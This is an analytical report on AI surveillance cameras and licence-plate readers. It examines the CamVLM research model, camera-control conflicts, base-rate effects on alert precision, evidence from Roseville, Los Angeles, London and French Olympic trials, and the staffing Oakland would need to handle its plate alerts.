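Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Cameras*, applied the idea to surveillance video. Their model, CamVLM, starts with a view of the central ninth of the picture. Once a second, it looks at its current view and chooses to keep it, move it, or zoom in or out. When the video ends, the model has to answer the question using only the views it selected.

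Zhang and colleagues tested CamVLM on recorded videos, moving a rectangle around inside each frame instead of moving a real camera. The rectangle moves instantly, unlike a motorized camera, and enlarging part of a recording cannot add detail the original camera didn't capture. The researchers acknowledge that tests on physical cameras are still to come.

They built CamVLM from Qwen3-VL, an existing model, in two stages:

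1. **Learning from examples.** The model studied 13,133 surveillance videos with descriptions and event labels, seeing the whole frame. It also studied 53,059 examples of camera movement. A program had generated these movements by following the outlines of objects in general videos, including ones of fighting tigers and playing pandas.
2. **Learning by trial and error.** For each question, the model tried eight different sequences of movements. Training then favoured the sequences that scored above the group's average. A correct answer earned one point, and keeping the relevant objects in view earned up to 0.6 more.

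The main test used 1,000 videos, 100 for each of ten categories, including theft, violence, fire and normal activity. Nine-tenths of the videos therefore show something wrong, unlike the footage from almost any real camera. Zhang and colleagues describe the collection as real-world video, but one of its sources, GTA-Crime, is synthetic. A second test had 1,190 questions about traffic videos and gave harder questions more weight.

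| Model and view | Correct event category | Traffic question score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, whole frame | 46.0% | not reported |
| Qwen3-VL, fixed central ninth | 36.7% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, moving view | 44.0% | 45.9% |
| CamVLM, whole frame | 75.6% | not reported |
| CamVLM, fixed central ninth | not reported | 47.4% |
| CamVLM, moving view | 70.5% | 57.0% |

Zhang and colleagues credit camera control with an improvement of 33.8 percentage points in naming the event, from 36.7 to 70.5. But this compares an untrained model with a fixed view to a trained model with a moving one. Letting the untrained model move its view added only 7.3 points. Training it and showing it the whole frame added 29.6 points with no camera movement. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from training on thousands of similar videos.

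The traffic test better separates the effect of training from that of moving the view. Training raised the score by 6.1 points with the view fixed, and moving the view added another 9.6. This is decent evidence that following the target helps a model that can see only part of the scene. However, CamVLM was not far ahead of every other model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 54.9 per cent with the view fixed in the centre, and beat CamVLM on two of the five question types.

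CamVLM also did worse with a moving view than with the whole frame, scoring 70.5 against 75.6 per cent for event categories and 69.7 against 76.3 for descriptions. This is unsurprising, since the whole frame contained everything the moving view could show. A real zoom lens would add detail, but this test can't measure whether that would make up for the lost surroundings. In difficult videos, CamVLM sometimes described running as walking or missed a fall.

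### When close-ups lead to more close-ups

Suppose the front gate and the back fence each have ten incidents a week. The software detects nine out of ten in a close-up and three out of ten in a wide view. In the first week, somebody happens to point the PTZ camera at the gate, so the gate produces nine alerts and the fence, seen only in a wide view, produces three. If the system sends the camera wherever there were the most alerts the week before, it will stay at the gate every week after that. After ten weeks the record shows 90 alerts for the gate and 30 for the fence, so the gate looks three times as dangerous even though both places had the same number of incidents.

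The same could happen with people. If the software wrongly marks someone as suspicious and zooms in, the closer view shows his hands, his bag and what he takes out of it, all of which the software could also misjudge. Meanwhile, a person outside the view can't trigger anything. If the software makes the original mistake more often with some groups of people, those groups will also get more of the extra attention.

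Axis's software can restrict tracking to periods when there is a radar alarm, so alerts direct cameras. Its first priority is to stay with the object it is already following. CamVLM's training rewarded keeping targets in view but not checking the rest of the scene. CamVLM's traffic results support the assumption that software recognises more when the target is in view.

Cameras in public places already zoom in on people who have done nothing unusual. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reports on Condor, a PTZ camera from the US surveillance company Flock, which customers can set to zoom in on people automatically. At least 60 were streaming to the open internet without a password. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* dates this lapse to December 2025. Reporters watched the cameras zoom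 in on a woman walking her dog and follow a man on rollerblades, who appeared on another exposed camera minutes later. Since people can also steer these cameras by hand, the footage alone doesn't prove that software chose every movement. 404 Media also didn't measure whether the close-ups led to more alerts.

The complete loop, in which an early mistake steers attention for weeks, is therefore an argument from how the parts work. There is also a reasonable argument against it. A close-up can show that the suspicious object was an umbrella, and Axis offers a setting that requires video analysis to confirm a radar alarm before it triggers further action. Zooming used this way should reduce false alerts. It does nothing for the back fence, however, because checking the gate's alerts more carefully cannot reveal what the camera missed elsewhere. An operator could test for that by giving the fence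 a close-up for one week in ten, whatever the alert record suggests. In the example above, its alerts would jump from three to nine. (The rules on when close-up viewing is lawful come later.)

### Who has the camera?

A guard may be using a camera to follow a man at the gate when an alarm goes off at the fence and the software tries to point the same camera there. Products handle this conflict differently. According to Avigilon's *PTZ control priority*, the guard sees a message and can stop the camera from moving to the alarm. If the alarm is already controlling the camera, the guard can take over with the joystick. A second alarm can take control only after the first has sent no movement instructions for five seconds.

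Axis's radar software likewise lets an operator take control of the camera by default. But according to the manual for an older Axis camera, the Q6044, an alarm takes priority over an ordinary operator, and only an administrator ranks higher. A guard who moves from the radar software to the Q6044 could lose control of the camera during an alarm without knowing why.

Automatic patrols, in which a PTZ camera cycles through set views, can conflict with a guard's manual control. Milestone's *Specify PTZ session timeouts* gives a default of 15 seconds before patrolling resumes after someone has steered the camera manually. This could easily be too short for a guard watching a man who is standing still, because the guard has no reason to touch the joystick. Milestone's *Reserve and release a PTZ session* describes how to hold the camera for longer, with a time limit in case the guard forgets to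 release it.

Patrolling also has blind periods. Milestone's *Ptz on event*, from the manual for an older recorder, explains that the system normally switches off motion detection while the camera moves between views, because the movement itself would trigger it. If a camera spends 10 seconds on each of four views and 2 seconds moving between them, a full round takes 48 seconds, and motion detection is off for 8 of them. The camera points at each view for only 21 per cent of the time. If someone takes 20 seconds to climb a fence in one of those views, the chance that the camera points there during any part of the climb is (20 + 10) ÷ 48, or about 63 per cent, so even perfect detection software would miss more than a third of such climbs.

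Recall measured on recorded video leaves these misses out because every test video shows the event. To count them, a control room needs a log of where each camera was pointing, how far it had zoomed in, who or what was controlling it, when motion detection was off, and which alarm requests a guard refused. If the back fence produced no alerts last night, staff could then check how many minutes any camera had it in view.

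## How often are the alerts right?

Most of a system's alerts can be false even if its software is hardly ever wrong. Suppose a city's cameras produce 1,000,000 tracks of people and vehicles a day, and 10 of them show something staff need to know about. The software catches 95 per cent of those events. It also has a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, meaning that it sends an alert for one harmless track in every thousand. On an average day, that gives:

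correct alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

precision = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Staff would have to open about 106 alerts to find one real event. The same calculation works for any system. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then:

precision = (*r* × *b*) ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

These alerts are still very informative. A track picked at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of showing a real event, while a track with an alert has a chance of about 1 in 106, which is nearly a thousand times as high. Even so, the alert is probably false, because real events are so rare.

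| Change to the system | Correct alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.01% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| One false alert per 105,000 harmless tracks | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |

Even if the software flagged every track it should, the share of correct alerts would barely change. For half the alerts to be correct, the software would have to flag harmless tracks about 105 times less often.

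People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the accuracy of the detector and forget how rare the event is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this idea to software that detects break-ins to computer systems. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits how well such software can perform, contrary to what people in the field had thought. In a later version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he added that the rate required may sometimes be too low to achieve. Erbacher and colleagues (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that researchers should study false positives as closely as true ones.

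Precision also depends on where the system is used. Suppose the same software watches a locked depot, where only 200 tracks appear over several weeks and two of them are intruders. It would send an average of 1.9 correct alerts and 0.2 false ones, for a precision of about 91 per cent. A vendor could truthfully quote that figure to the city, even though precision there would be under 1 per cent.

### Four kinds of unhelpful alert

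So far, an alert has been either correct or false. In a real control room, an alert can waste someone's time in four ways, and the detection software is mistaken in only one of them:

| Kind of alert | Example |
|---|---|
| Misrecognition | A camera reads a 9 on a licence plate as an 8 |
| Outdated record | A camera reads the plate correctly, but police have already recovered the car |
| True event of no importance | A maintenance worker enters an area closed to the public |
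| Repeat | Five patrol cars at one scene all report the same plate |

People who count alerts have to decide which ones are errors. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) is the official evaluation of video analytics that French police and transport operators tried around the 2024 Paris Olympics. It separates "technical" false positives, where the software gets the scene wrong, from "operational" ones, where the software detects what its users set it to detect but the alert is no use to them.

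Precision can depend heavily on which alerts count as correct. During the Olympics, the railway company SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects. In 168 cases the software was wrong, usually because it had mistaken station furniture, a puddle or a reflection for luggage. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were about cleaning equipment. SNCF considered only 21 alerts relevant. The precision was therefore 38 per cent if all unattended objects count, but 8 per cent if only relevant alerts do.

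The second figure is closer to the share of actionable alerts, meaning correct alerts that the organisation can and should respond to. It is harder to compare between organisations because each one decides what is relevant.

### Misread plates in Roseville

The Roseville Police Department in California has published figures showing that its licence plate cameras misread the plate in 1,011 of 1,427 alerts about stolen cars and felonies, or 71 per cent. The other 416 alerts were correct matches. The local news site Davis Vanguard reports that the cameras come from Flock and that the alerts date from 2023 and 2024.

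Cameras could read most plates correctly and still produce Roseville's results, where 71 per cent of alerts were wrong. As an invented example, suppose they read 1,000,000 plates, of which 40 belong to wanted cars. They misread 2 per cent, and one misreading in 200 happens to match a plate on the hotlist. That produces about 100 false alerts and 39 correct ones, so 72 per cent of the alerts are wrong even though 98 per cent of the readings are right.

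Flock responded that Roseville's setup was unusual because the city used older hardware, mounted the cameras higher and farther from traffic than Flock usually recommends, and photographed only the rear of each car. (Roseville did that to avoid recording drivers' faces.) The company also says its cameras read more than 96 per cent of plate characters correctly under optimal conditions.

However, a plate has several characters, and one mistake makes the whole reading wrong. If errors were independent, the cameras could meet Flock's figure while misreading up to a quarter of seven-character plates, because 0.96 to the power of seven is about 0.75. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* notes that Flock has claimed accuracies from 93 to 99 per cent at various times. The number of wrong alerts cannot be calculated from these percentages alone,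 because it also depends on the length of the hotlist and how many wanted cars drive past.

Flock's explanation may well account for part of the problem, but some mistakes recurred. The cameras read a 9 as an 8 on one man's plate at least six times, and the false alerts continued after he agreed to remove a plate cover. In April 2025, a police supervisor told Flock that 16 of the previous week's 17 alerts were wrong. Flock says performance has improved a lot since 2024. The police have not confirmed this because their figures for 2025 and 2026 are incomplete, and one bad week is too little evidence to judge the claim.

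The police also complained that the cameras had missed wanted cars, including some linked to mailbox burglaries. Nobody has published what share of passing wanted cars the cameras flagged, but detection was evidently unreliable despite all the false alerts.

According to the police, none of the misreadings led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher first compares the picture with the listed plate, which should catch a misreading. The dispatcher then asks the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted, which should catch an outdated record. Before any stop, an officer must also read the plate on the car itself. Roseville received only about two of these alerts a day, so staff had time for these checks. The checks would be much harder to do with Oakland's volume of alerts.

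Roseville still uses the cameras, and its police meet with Flock twice a month to discuss the cameras' performance. California Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal has called for a statewide examination of how reliable plate readers are.

### Stolen cars that were no longer stolen

Los Angeles police found that alerts could be unhelpful even when the camera had read the plate correctly. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined alerts from August and September 2025, which came from Axon cameras installed in about 1,500 patrol cars. For 161 alerts, officers confirmed that the plate matched, but further investigation showed that the car was not stolen. Alerts in the same two months led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles.

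News reports combined the two numbers into an error rate of 32.3 per cent, which does not appear in the audit. It comes from dividing 161 by the sum of 161 and 337. It therefore measures how often a car turned out not to be stolen among alerts that ended in one of those two ways. With other denominators, the same 161 alerts give very different percentages:

| Denominator | Number | Share found not stolen |
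|---|---|---|
| Cars recovered or found not stolen | 498 | 32.3% |
| Different plates that triggered alerts | 5,911 | 2.7% |
| All alerts, including repeats | 50,183 | 0.3% |

None of these figures is the true share of outdated records. The log lists 4,575 alerts as "no action taken", which the software also records when an officer selects nothing. Some of those cars may have been stolen and others not. In another 1,182 cases, the recorded action did not match what had happened, often because several officers had logged the same incident. These categories add up to more than 5,911, so some must overlap. The Office of the Inspector General warns that the data are neither complete nor accurate.

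The alerts behind the 32.3 per cent figure came from Axon's cameras, although Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* attributes the figure to cameras supplied by Flock. Axon's cameras had read the plates correctly, so the fault was probably in the hotlists. Plates in California's state database stay there until the agency that entered them removes them. Entries from the county sheriff also have no automatic expiry date, but those that Los Angeles police add by hand expire after three days.

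It is also unclear how many of the 161 alerts led to a stop. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026) says that police pulled over 161 innocent people, and the headline of 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* makes a similar claim. The audit says only that "subsequent investigations" showed the cars were not stolen. In some cases, an officer may have just checked a database from the patrol car without stopping anyone.

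Still, outdated records are dangerous. The alert does not immediately show why a plate is on the list, so officers have to look it up. In 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrests, officers used high-risk tactics, which generally involve drawing weapons and ordering people out of the car. The Institute for Justice (2026), a group that campaigns against such surveillance, describes a case from August 2026 in which officers stopped an innocent person at gunpoint over a vehicle that should not have been on the list. It also describes stops caused by misread plates, including those of two motoring journalists. The Institute does not give the total number of alerts, so its cases show that such stops happen but not how often.

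Repeats were far more common than either error. The 50,183 alerts concerned 5,911 plates, or about 8.5 alerts per plate. Many came from several patrol cars arriving at the same scene and reading the same plate. If every alert after the first for a plate counts as a repeat, 88 per cent of the alerts were repeats. That figure is probably too high, since officers may want to know that a stolen car has reappeared a week later.

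The inspector general recommended suspending new cameras and contracts until the public had been consulted and the department had reassessed its suppliers. He also asked for a standard way of recording stops, which would let a future audit calculate the missing percentages. The police then let their agreement with Flock expire. According to Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*, Flock called this a pause and hoped to restore the partnership. The inspector general's office also invited the public to a listening session on 30 July. Ending the agreement may address the audit's concerns about data sharing, but it leaves the Axon cameras and the outdated hotlists in place.

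### Correct alerts that nobody needed

Transport for London (TfL) tested video analytics from October 2022 to September 2023 at Willesden Green, an Underground station with cameras about 20 years old. *Smart Stations*, TfL's review of the trial, reports more than 44,000 alerts. The system automatically marked 25,000 of them as acknowledged and sent over 19,000 to station supervisors, an average of 55 a day.

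| Type of alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 |
| Entering a closed area | just over 7,000 |
| Safeguarding, such as crossing the yellow line or sitting on a bench for over 10 minutes | over 4,500 |
| Unfolded bicycles and e-scooters | 644 |
| Passengers stranded at gates or stairs | 127 |
| Unattended items | 76 |
| Raised arms | 66 |
| Wheelchairs | 59 |
| Weapons | 6 |

The totals include staged tests. The station had no reported weapons incidents, so the six weapons alerts probably came from tests in which a police officer carried a machete and a handgun, although some could have been false alarms.

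Some alerts were accurate but not useful. TfL describes the software as very accurate at finding litter such as newspapers and paper cups, but the station already had a regular cleaning schedule, and the alerts annoyed staff so much that TfL turned them off. The software also correctly detected people passing through a gate at the end of a platform, but they were often drivers who had just emptied a terminating train, so TfL removed that gate from the trial. The bicycle alerts failed because the software could not distinguish, for example, an e-scooter from a child's scooter.

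Nobody was available to answer the fare evasion alerts, which exceeded 300 on some days. TfL had agreed with the unions not to send them to station staff, for fear of violence, and planned to have its ticket inspectors review them instead. TfL considered the detections highly accurate, so it had the system acknowledge them automatically. That avoided a backlog, but an "acknowledged" alert might never have been seen by anyone.

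Supervisors could mark an alert as valid and needing action, valid but needing no action, or invalid. Those labels would have been ideal for measuring precision and usefulness. TfL instead emphasises that staff acknowledged over 60 per cent of the alerts sent to them. Since marking an alert "invalid" also counts as acknowledging it, this figure does not show how many alerts were right.

According to TfL, the system detected several people during the trial who had fallen and needed help, and alerts about rough sleepers let staff check on them early.

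A later trial, on London's Docklands Light Railway, was much narrower. Its software looks for people and objects on the tracks and ignores trains, according to Keolis' *We were delighted that a trial we delivered at Customs House station*. A person on the tracks nearly always matters, which removes one of the main problems at Willesden Green. ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* reported that TfL was looking for more places to hold such trials in 2025.

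### Which events does the software recognise?

The French trial is the best source for comparing types of event, because several organisations used similar software and counted their false alerts. The figures below for SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP are from the Olympics, and the Paris police figures are from the Paralympics.

| Event | Organisation | Alerts | Correct | Judged relevant |
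|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden area | RATP | 1,546 | 79% | 11 |
| Crowd too dense | RATP | 346 | 88% | 1 |
| Abandoned object | RATP | 193 | 22% | 2 |
| Abandoned object | SNCF | 270 | 38% | 21 |
| Crowd too dense | Paris police | 401 | 90% | not given separately |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police | 21 | 100% | not given separately |
| Fire | Paris police | 7 | 57% | not given separately |

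Software does best with events defined mostly by position or direction, such as a person crossing a line or walking the wrong way. Even then, perspective can cause mistakes. Someone standing safely on a platform may appear to be on the tracks because their head and chest overlap the rails in the flat image. At one Olympic site, branches, animals and insects also triggered intrusion alerts.

An abandoned bag is harder to recognise because the software has to link the bag to its owner. It may miss an owner who is just outside the picture, or who is sitting down in clothes the same colour as the wall. It may also take a passing stranger for the owner of a bag that really has been abandoned. The French software could not tell one person from another, so it could not correct this error. It also sometimes mistook people sitting still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects.

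The software was worse at detecting fires and falls. It raised fire alerts for car lights, illuminated signs and sunlight on fountains. The police tested fall detection during setup and abandoned it because of the false alerts. In Cannes, the software once flagged the pavement as a person lying on the ground. Cannes also tested gun detection during its film festival. The software raised alerts for outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, but missed some guns that police officers were carrying against their bodies. It did better at the Christmas market, where the cameras were lower, and detected soldiers' weapons and a toy gun won at a stall.

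Even the successful categories produced few useful alerts. About three-quarters of RATP's 2,085 alerts in the table were correct, but RATP judged only 14 of them relevant, or 0.7 per cent. The Comité d'évaluation also mentions 62 cases that RATP passed to its security control room for another check, so "relevant" may have been a strict standard. The Paris police did better, acting on 55 of 431 detections.

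The most extreme result came from Cannes, where the software produced 37,194 alarms during the film festival, with one officer per shift assigned to it. Officers dealt with 25,639 of the alarms, and none of those required anyone to go to the scene. The city later raised the thresholds and chose its cameras more carefully, and staff reported far fewer false alerts.

A low number of alerts can also be misleading. Some organisations set crowd alerts to trigger only above five people per square metre, and there were none at the Cannes festival. RATP set its threshold for sudden crowd movements so high that the software sent no alerts for them during the Olympics. The lack of alerts could mean that nothing happened or that the software missed something.

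Someone would have had to watch the same video to record what the software missed, and the organisations rarely did this. The software once detected two police patrols entering a closed area, and the committee asked whether there had been any others. The police checked and found none. The recall was therefore two out of two, which is encouraging, but two cases are far too few to rely on.

The committee concluded that the software had a "limited but real" operational value. During the Olympics, SNCF sent staff to the scene in response to an alert only three times, each time for an intrusion. The committee argued that interventions are an incomplete measure, since an alert can also lead someone to check a scene and rule out a danger. This is reasonable, but it could justify almost any number of false alerts unless somebody also counts the time spent on them.

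French politicians have been similarly undecided. *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025) reported on the trial to the Senate in February 2025. The Senate's summary describes the results as too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and leans towards extending the trial. A National Assembly report called the technology interesting but said it was too early to judge. *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* (Dumortier, 2026) notes that neither the parliamentary reports nor the committee credited the technology with a significant part in the Games' security. A bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics has since taken up the experiment again.

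### Why test scores don't predict the workload

A benchmark, such as the one used for CamVLM, usually contains far more real events than a normal day does. If the software from the start of this section were tested on a set of tracks in which half showed real events, its precision would be 99.9 per cent, but on the city's cameras it would still be 0.9 per cent.

Most tests are also too small to measure very rare mistakes. Suppose the software examines 1,000 harmless clips without a false alert. Its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, because a system with that rate would get through 1,000 clips without a mistake about 5 per cent of the time. In the city, 0.3 per cent would mean 3,000 false alerts a day. A test would need about 315,000 harmless tracks, with no false alerts, to show with the same confidence that the software sends no more than one false alert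 per 105,000.

Two systems can also both be described as 99.9 per cent accurate and produce very different numbers of false alerts, because the percentage may refer to frames or to tracks. A camera recording 25 frames a second produces 2,160,000 frames a day. If the software is wrong about 0.1 per cent of frames and sends an alert each time, that camera will produce 2,160 false alerts a day. If the software is wrong about 0.1 per cent of tracks and the camera records 2,000 tracks a day, it will produce two.

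The French committee found that results in real use differed from those in the laboratory, and that cameras farther from the scene produced more false alerts. Technicians had set up the software in good weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics made detection so much worse that staff had to switch some cameras off temporarily. At the Gare du Nord, furniture added for the Games caused false alerts about abandoned objects. Knocking a camera out of position could also shift the zone it was meant to monitor.

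Mistakes of this kind tend to repeat. RATP's software waited at least 30 seconds before sending another alert of the same type from the same zone. If a cleaner left a trolley in a zone for an hour, the software could send up to 120 alerts about it, but a benchmark with one picture of the trolley would count only one mistake.

The number of false alerts per camera per day avoids many of these problems, if someone measures it at the site for long enough to include bad weather and busy days. It includes repeated alerts and does not depend on how the software divides up the video. A manager can also multiply it by the number of cameras and the time needed to judge each alert to estimate how much staff time false alerts take each day.

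SNCF has about 20,000 cameras in its stations and only a few dozen people watching video. If each camera produced one false alert a day, staff would have 20,000 to judge daily. At three minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts. The rate could be higher. TfL mentions 24 cameras feeding the system at Willesden Green, so supervisors there received about 2.3 alerts per camera per day, including correct ones.

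Separate counts for each type of event are more useful than one total, because poor results in one category can hide good results in several others. The figure should also be reported with recall, the share of real events that the software detects. The French committee wanted staff to stage events during normal operation, for example by leaving a bag on a platform. If staff left 20 bags over a month and the software reported 12, the operator would know that the software had missed 8.

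## What happens when alerts arrive faster than staff can answer them?

The police in Oakland, California, have 290 licence plate cameras on street light and traffic light poles. In 2025 the cameras read 638,747,333 plates and produced 1,099,837 hotlist alerts, about one for every 581 reads. These figures come from the police department's annual report on the cameras, printed in the June *Meeting Agenda* (2026) of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, a city body that reviews police surveillance technology.

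| Whose hotlist | Alerts in 2025 | Monthly average, July–December 2024 | Monthly average, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official state and national lists | 657,345 | about 35,400 | about 54,800 |
| Oakland police's own lists | 111,587 | about 1,000 | about 9,300 |
| Other agencies' lists | 330,905 | about 4,800 | about 27,600 |
| **Total** | **1,099,837** | **about 41,200** | **about 91,700** |

The cameras only started operating in July 2024, so alert counts were probably low in the first months. Even so, alerts from the lists the department controls grew almost tenfold.

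### The alerts that Oakland doesn't send out

Most of the million alerts concerned stolen plates and stolen vehicles. The department says in its report that both types "remain deactivated" because there are too many for its staff, who also answer emergency calls. Alerts about felony vehicles, meaning cars linked to serious crimes, stayed on. For those, officers broadcast or email the details, search the area and sometimes ask for plain-clothes officers or a helicopter.

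Staff probably still saw some of the "deactivated" alerts. Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026) reports a talk by Gabriel Urquiza, an Oakland police lieutenant, who said that stolen-vehicle alerts stayed active in the city's control room but did not go directly to patrol officers. Staff there looked for cars whose movements suggested a robbery or another serious crime, and passed those on. Urquiza also said Oakland introduced the system slowly and never had to withdraw anything for lack of resources. If so, headlines about Oakland turning its alerts off are somewhat misleading, since patrol officers may never have received them. Neither Urquiza's talk nor the annual report gives the number of stolen-vehicle alerts the control room reviewed.

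As a compromise, Oakland had considered turning on the stolen-plate and stolen-vehicle alerts only when there were fewer calls, for example from 1 to 4 a.m., according to the previous year's report in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025). Flock, which supplies the cameras, had no feature for this and still had none a year later. The department had also learned that larger police agencies had turned off the same two types of alert, so Oakland's problem is not unusual.

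Oakland may still have some bargaining power because its new contract with Flock had not been executed in late August 2026, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026). KTVU's *Debate grows over Flock license plate cameras in Alameda County* reports that the City Council approved the two-year contract 7 to 1 in December 2025.

### A mistake in the official figures

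The annual report's breakdown by type of alert contains errors. It gives two figures for felony vehicles, 92,326 and 3,779, and labels the smaller one as 2024. However, the official lists produce three main types of alert, and these add up to the official total only if the smaller figure belongs to 2025:

620,331 stolen plates + 33,235 stolen vehicles + 3,779 felony vehicles = 657,345

The previous year's report gives 2,326 felony-vehicle alerts for 2024, so 92,326 is probably that number with a stray 9 in front. Similarly, 528,600 and 75,799 seem to be 28,600 and 5,799 with an extra first digit.

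The error matters because felony-vehicle alerts are the ones officers go out to answer. The larger number would mean 253 a day, while the smaller one means about 10. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission accepted the report on 4 June by five votes to none. The draft minutes, in its *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for July, record a discussion about sharing data to investigate illegal dumping, but no correction of the alert figures.

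### Why a queue grows

Whether staff can keep up depends on the arrival rate, which is the number of alerts per hour, and the handling time, which is how long a person needs for each one. Together with the number of staff, they determine utilisation, the work arriving per hour divided by the work the staff can do per hour:

utilisation = (alerts per hour × minutes per alert) ÷ (staff × 60 minutes)

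Oakland's 1,099,837 alerts over 8,760 hours average 125.55 an hour. This example assumes that one team reviews them all and spends three minutes on each. A quick glance would rarely be enough under Oakland's rules. Staff must check the plate through a state police database before taking enforcement action based on an alert, and officers must also confirm that the plate, make, model and colour all match before stopping anyone.

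At three minutes each, the alerts create 377 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 6.3 people busy. Six people can do only 360 minutes of work in that time, so their utilisation is 105 per cent. They finish 120 alerts an hour, and the other 5.55 join a backlog that grows by 133 alerts a day. After a week, about 930 alerts have piled up, and a new one waits almost eight hours before anybody opens it. After 30 days, the wait is 33 hours. The backlog never shrinks because the team has no spare time to catch up.

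Below 100 per cent, the backlog stops growing without limit, but alerts can still wait a long time. This is because they don't arrive at regular intervals. A reviewer who has nothing to do at 10:00 can't use that time to work on the four alerts that will arrive together at 10:20. With one reviewer, and alerts that arrive at random and vary in difficulty, the usual formula is:

average wait = handling time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

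| Alerts an hour | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 19.8 | 99% | 297 minutes |

Going from 10 alerts an hour to 16 adds nine minutes to the wait, but going from 18 to 19 adds half an hour. Adding a few cameras when staff are at 80 per cent of capacity might therefore push the wait from minutes to hours, though a manager who sees staff coping well could easily conclude that there is room for more.

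### How many people would Oakland need?

For a team that shares one queue, the standard tool is the Erlang C formula, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges. Call the work *a*, measured in people (6.28 for Oakland), and the number of staff *n*. The formula first calculates:

X = (*a*ⁿ ÷ *n*!) × *n* ÷ (*n* − *a*)

The chance that an alert has to wait is then:

X ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*² ÷ 2! + … + *a*ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ (*n* − 1)! + X)

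With seven people, X is about 739 and the other terms add up to about 299, so the chance is 739 ÷ 1,038, or 71 per cent. The average wait is that chance multiplied by the handling time and divided by the spare staff:

0.71 × 3 ÷ (7 − 6.28) ≈ 3 minutes

| People on duty | Utilisation | Alerts that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 105% | eventually all | grows without limit |
| 7 | 90% | 71% | 3 minutes |
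| 8 | 78% | 43% | 44 seconds |
| 9 | 70% | 24% | 16 seconds |
| 10 | 63% | 13% | 6 seconds |

Six reviewers cannot keep up with the alerts. Adding a seventh cuts the wait to three minutes, and adding two more cuts it to 16 seconds. The nine reviewers then have nothing to do for 30 per cent of their shift. Someone looking for savings will probably notice this idle time, but without it the reviewers could not answer alerts so quickly.

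Keeping one seat filled at every hour of the year takes slightly more than four people, so seven seats need about 29 staff and nine need about 38. Both totals exceed the 24 line staff at the largest model centre in the CJTTEC brief.

Sharing one queue also shortens the wait considerably. If the alerts were split equally among the seven reviewers by area of the city, utilisation would still be 90 per cent, but the average wait would rise from 3 minutes to 26. This is because one reviewer would sometimes be idle while another had six alerts waiting.

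Erlang C assumes that alerts arrive independently at a constant average rate, that handling times vary widely, that anyone can take any alert, and that every alert waits until someone answers it. The assumption about handling times is too pessimistic, and waits would be roughly half as long if every alert took exactly three minutes. Alerts also don't arrive independently. One stolen car driving past five cameras sends five alerts close together, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts. Oakland also has no single team reviewing every alert, and other agencies presumably handle the alerts from their own lists. Without those agencies' alerts, the total falls to 88 an hour, or 4.4 people's work. Without alerts for stolen plates and vehicles as well, it falls to 13 an hour, which is less than one person's work.

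### Looking is cheaper than going

So far the staff have only looked at alerts. Someone may then have to drive to the place, search for the car, stop it and deal with the people inside. If one officer spends 30 minutes on each response, a response takes ten times as long as a review, and so needs ten times as many people:

| Type of alert | Alerts in 2025 | Alerts an hour | Officers always occupied |
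|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen plate | 620,331 | 70.8 | 35.4 |
| Other agencies' lists | 330,905 | 37.8 | 18.9 |
| Oakland's own lists | 111,587 | 12.7 | 6.4 |
| Stolen vehicle | 33,235 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Felony vehicle | 3,779 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **1,099,837** | **125.6** | **62.8** |

Keeping 63 officers on this work around the clock would take about 264 officers. Urquiza put Oakland's operational strength at around 500, down from more than 700, so more than half the force would do nothing but answer plate alerts. This estimate is too high in one respect, because many alerts don't require a visit. For example, detectives sometimes put a car on one of the department's own lists just to learn where it goes.

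The table makes the decision about stolen plates look unavoidable. The decision about stolen vehicles is less obvious, since those alerts were only a nineteenth as common as stolen plate alerts and would occupy about two officers if each took one officer 30 minutes. But that is optimistic for a stolen car. If each alert took four officers one hour, stolen vehicle alerts alone would occupy 15 officers at all times, and felony vehicle alerts would still occupy fewer than two.

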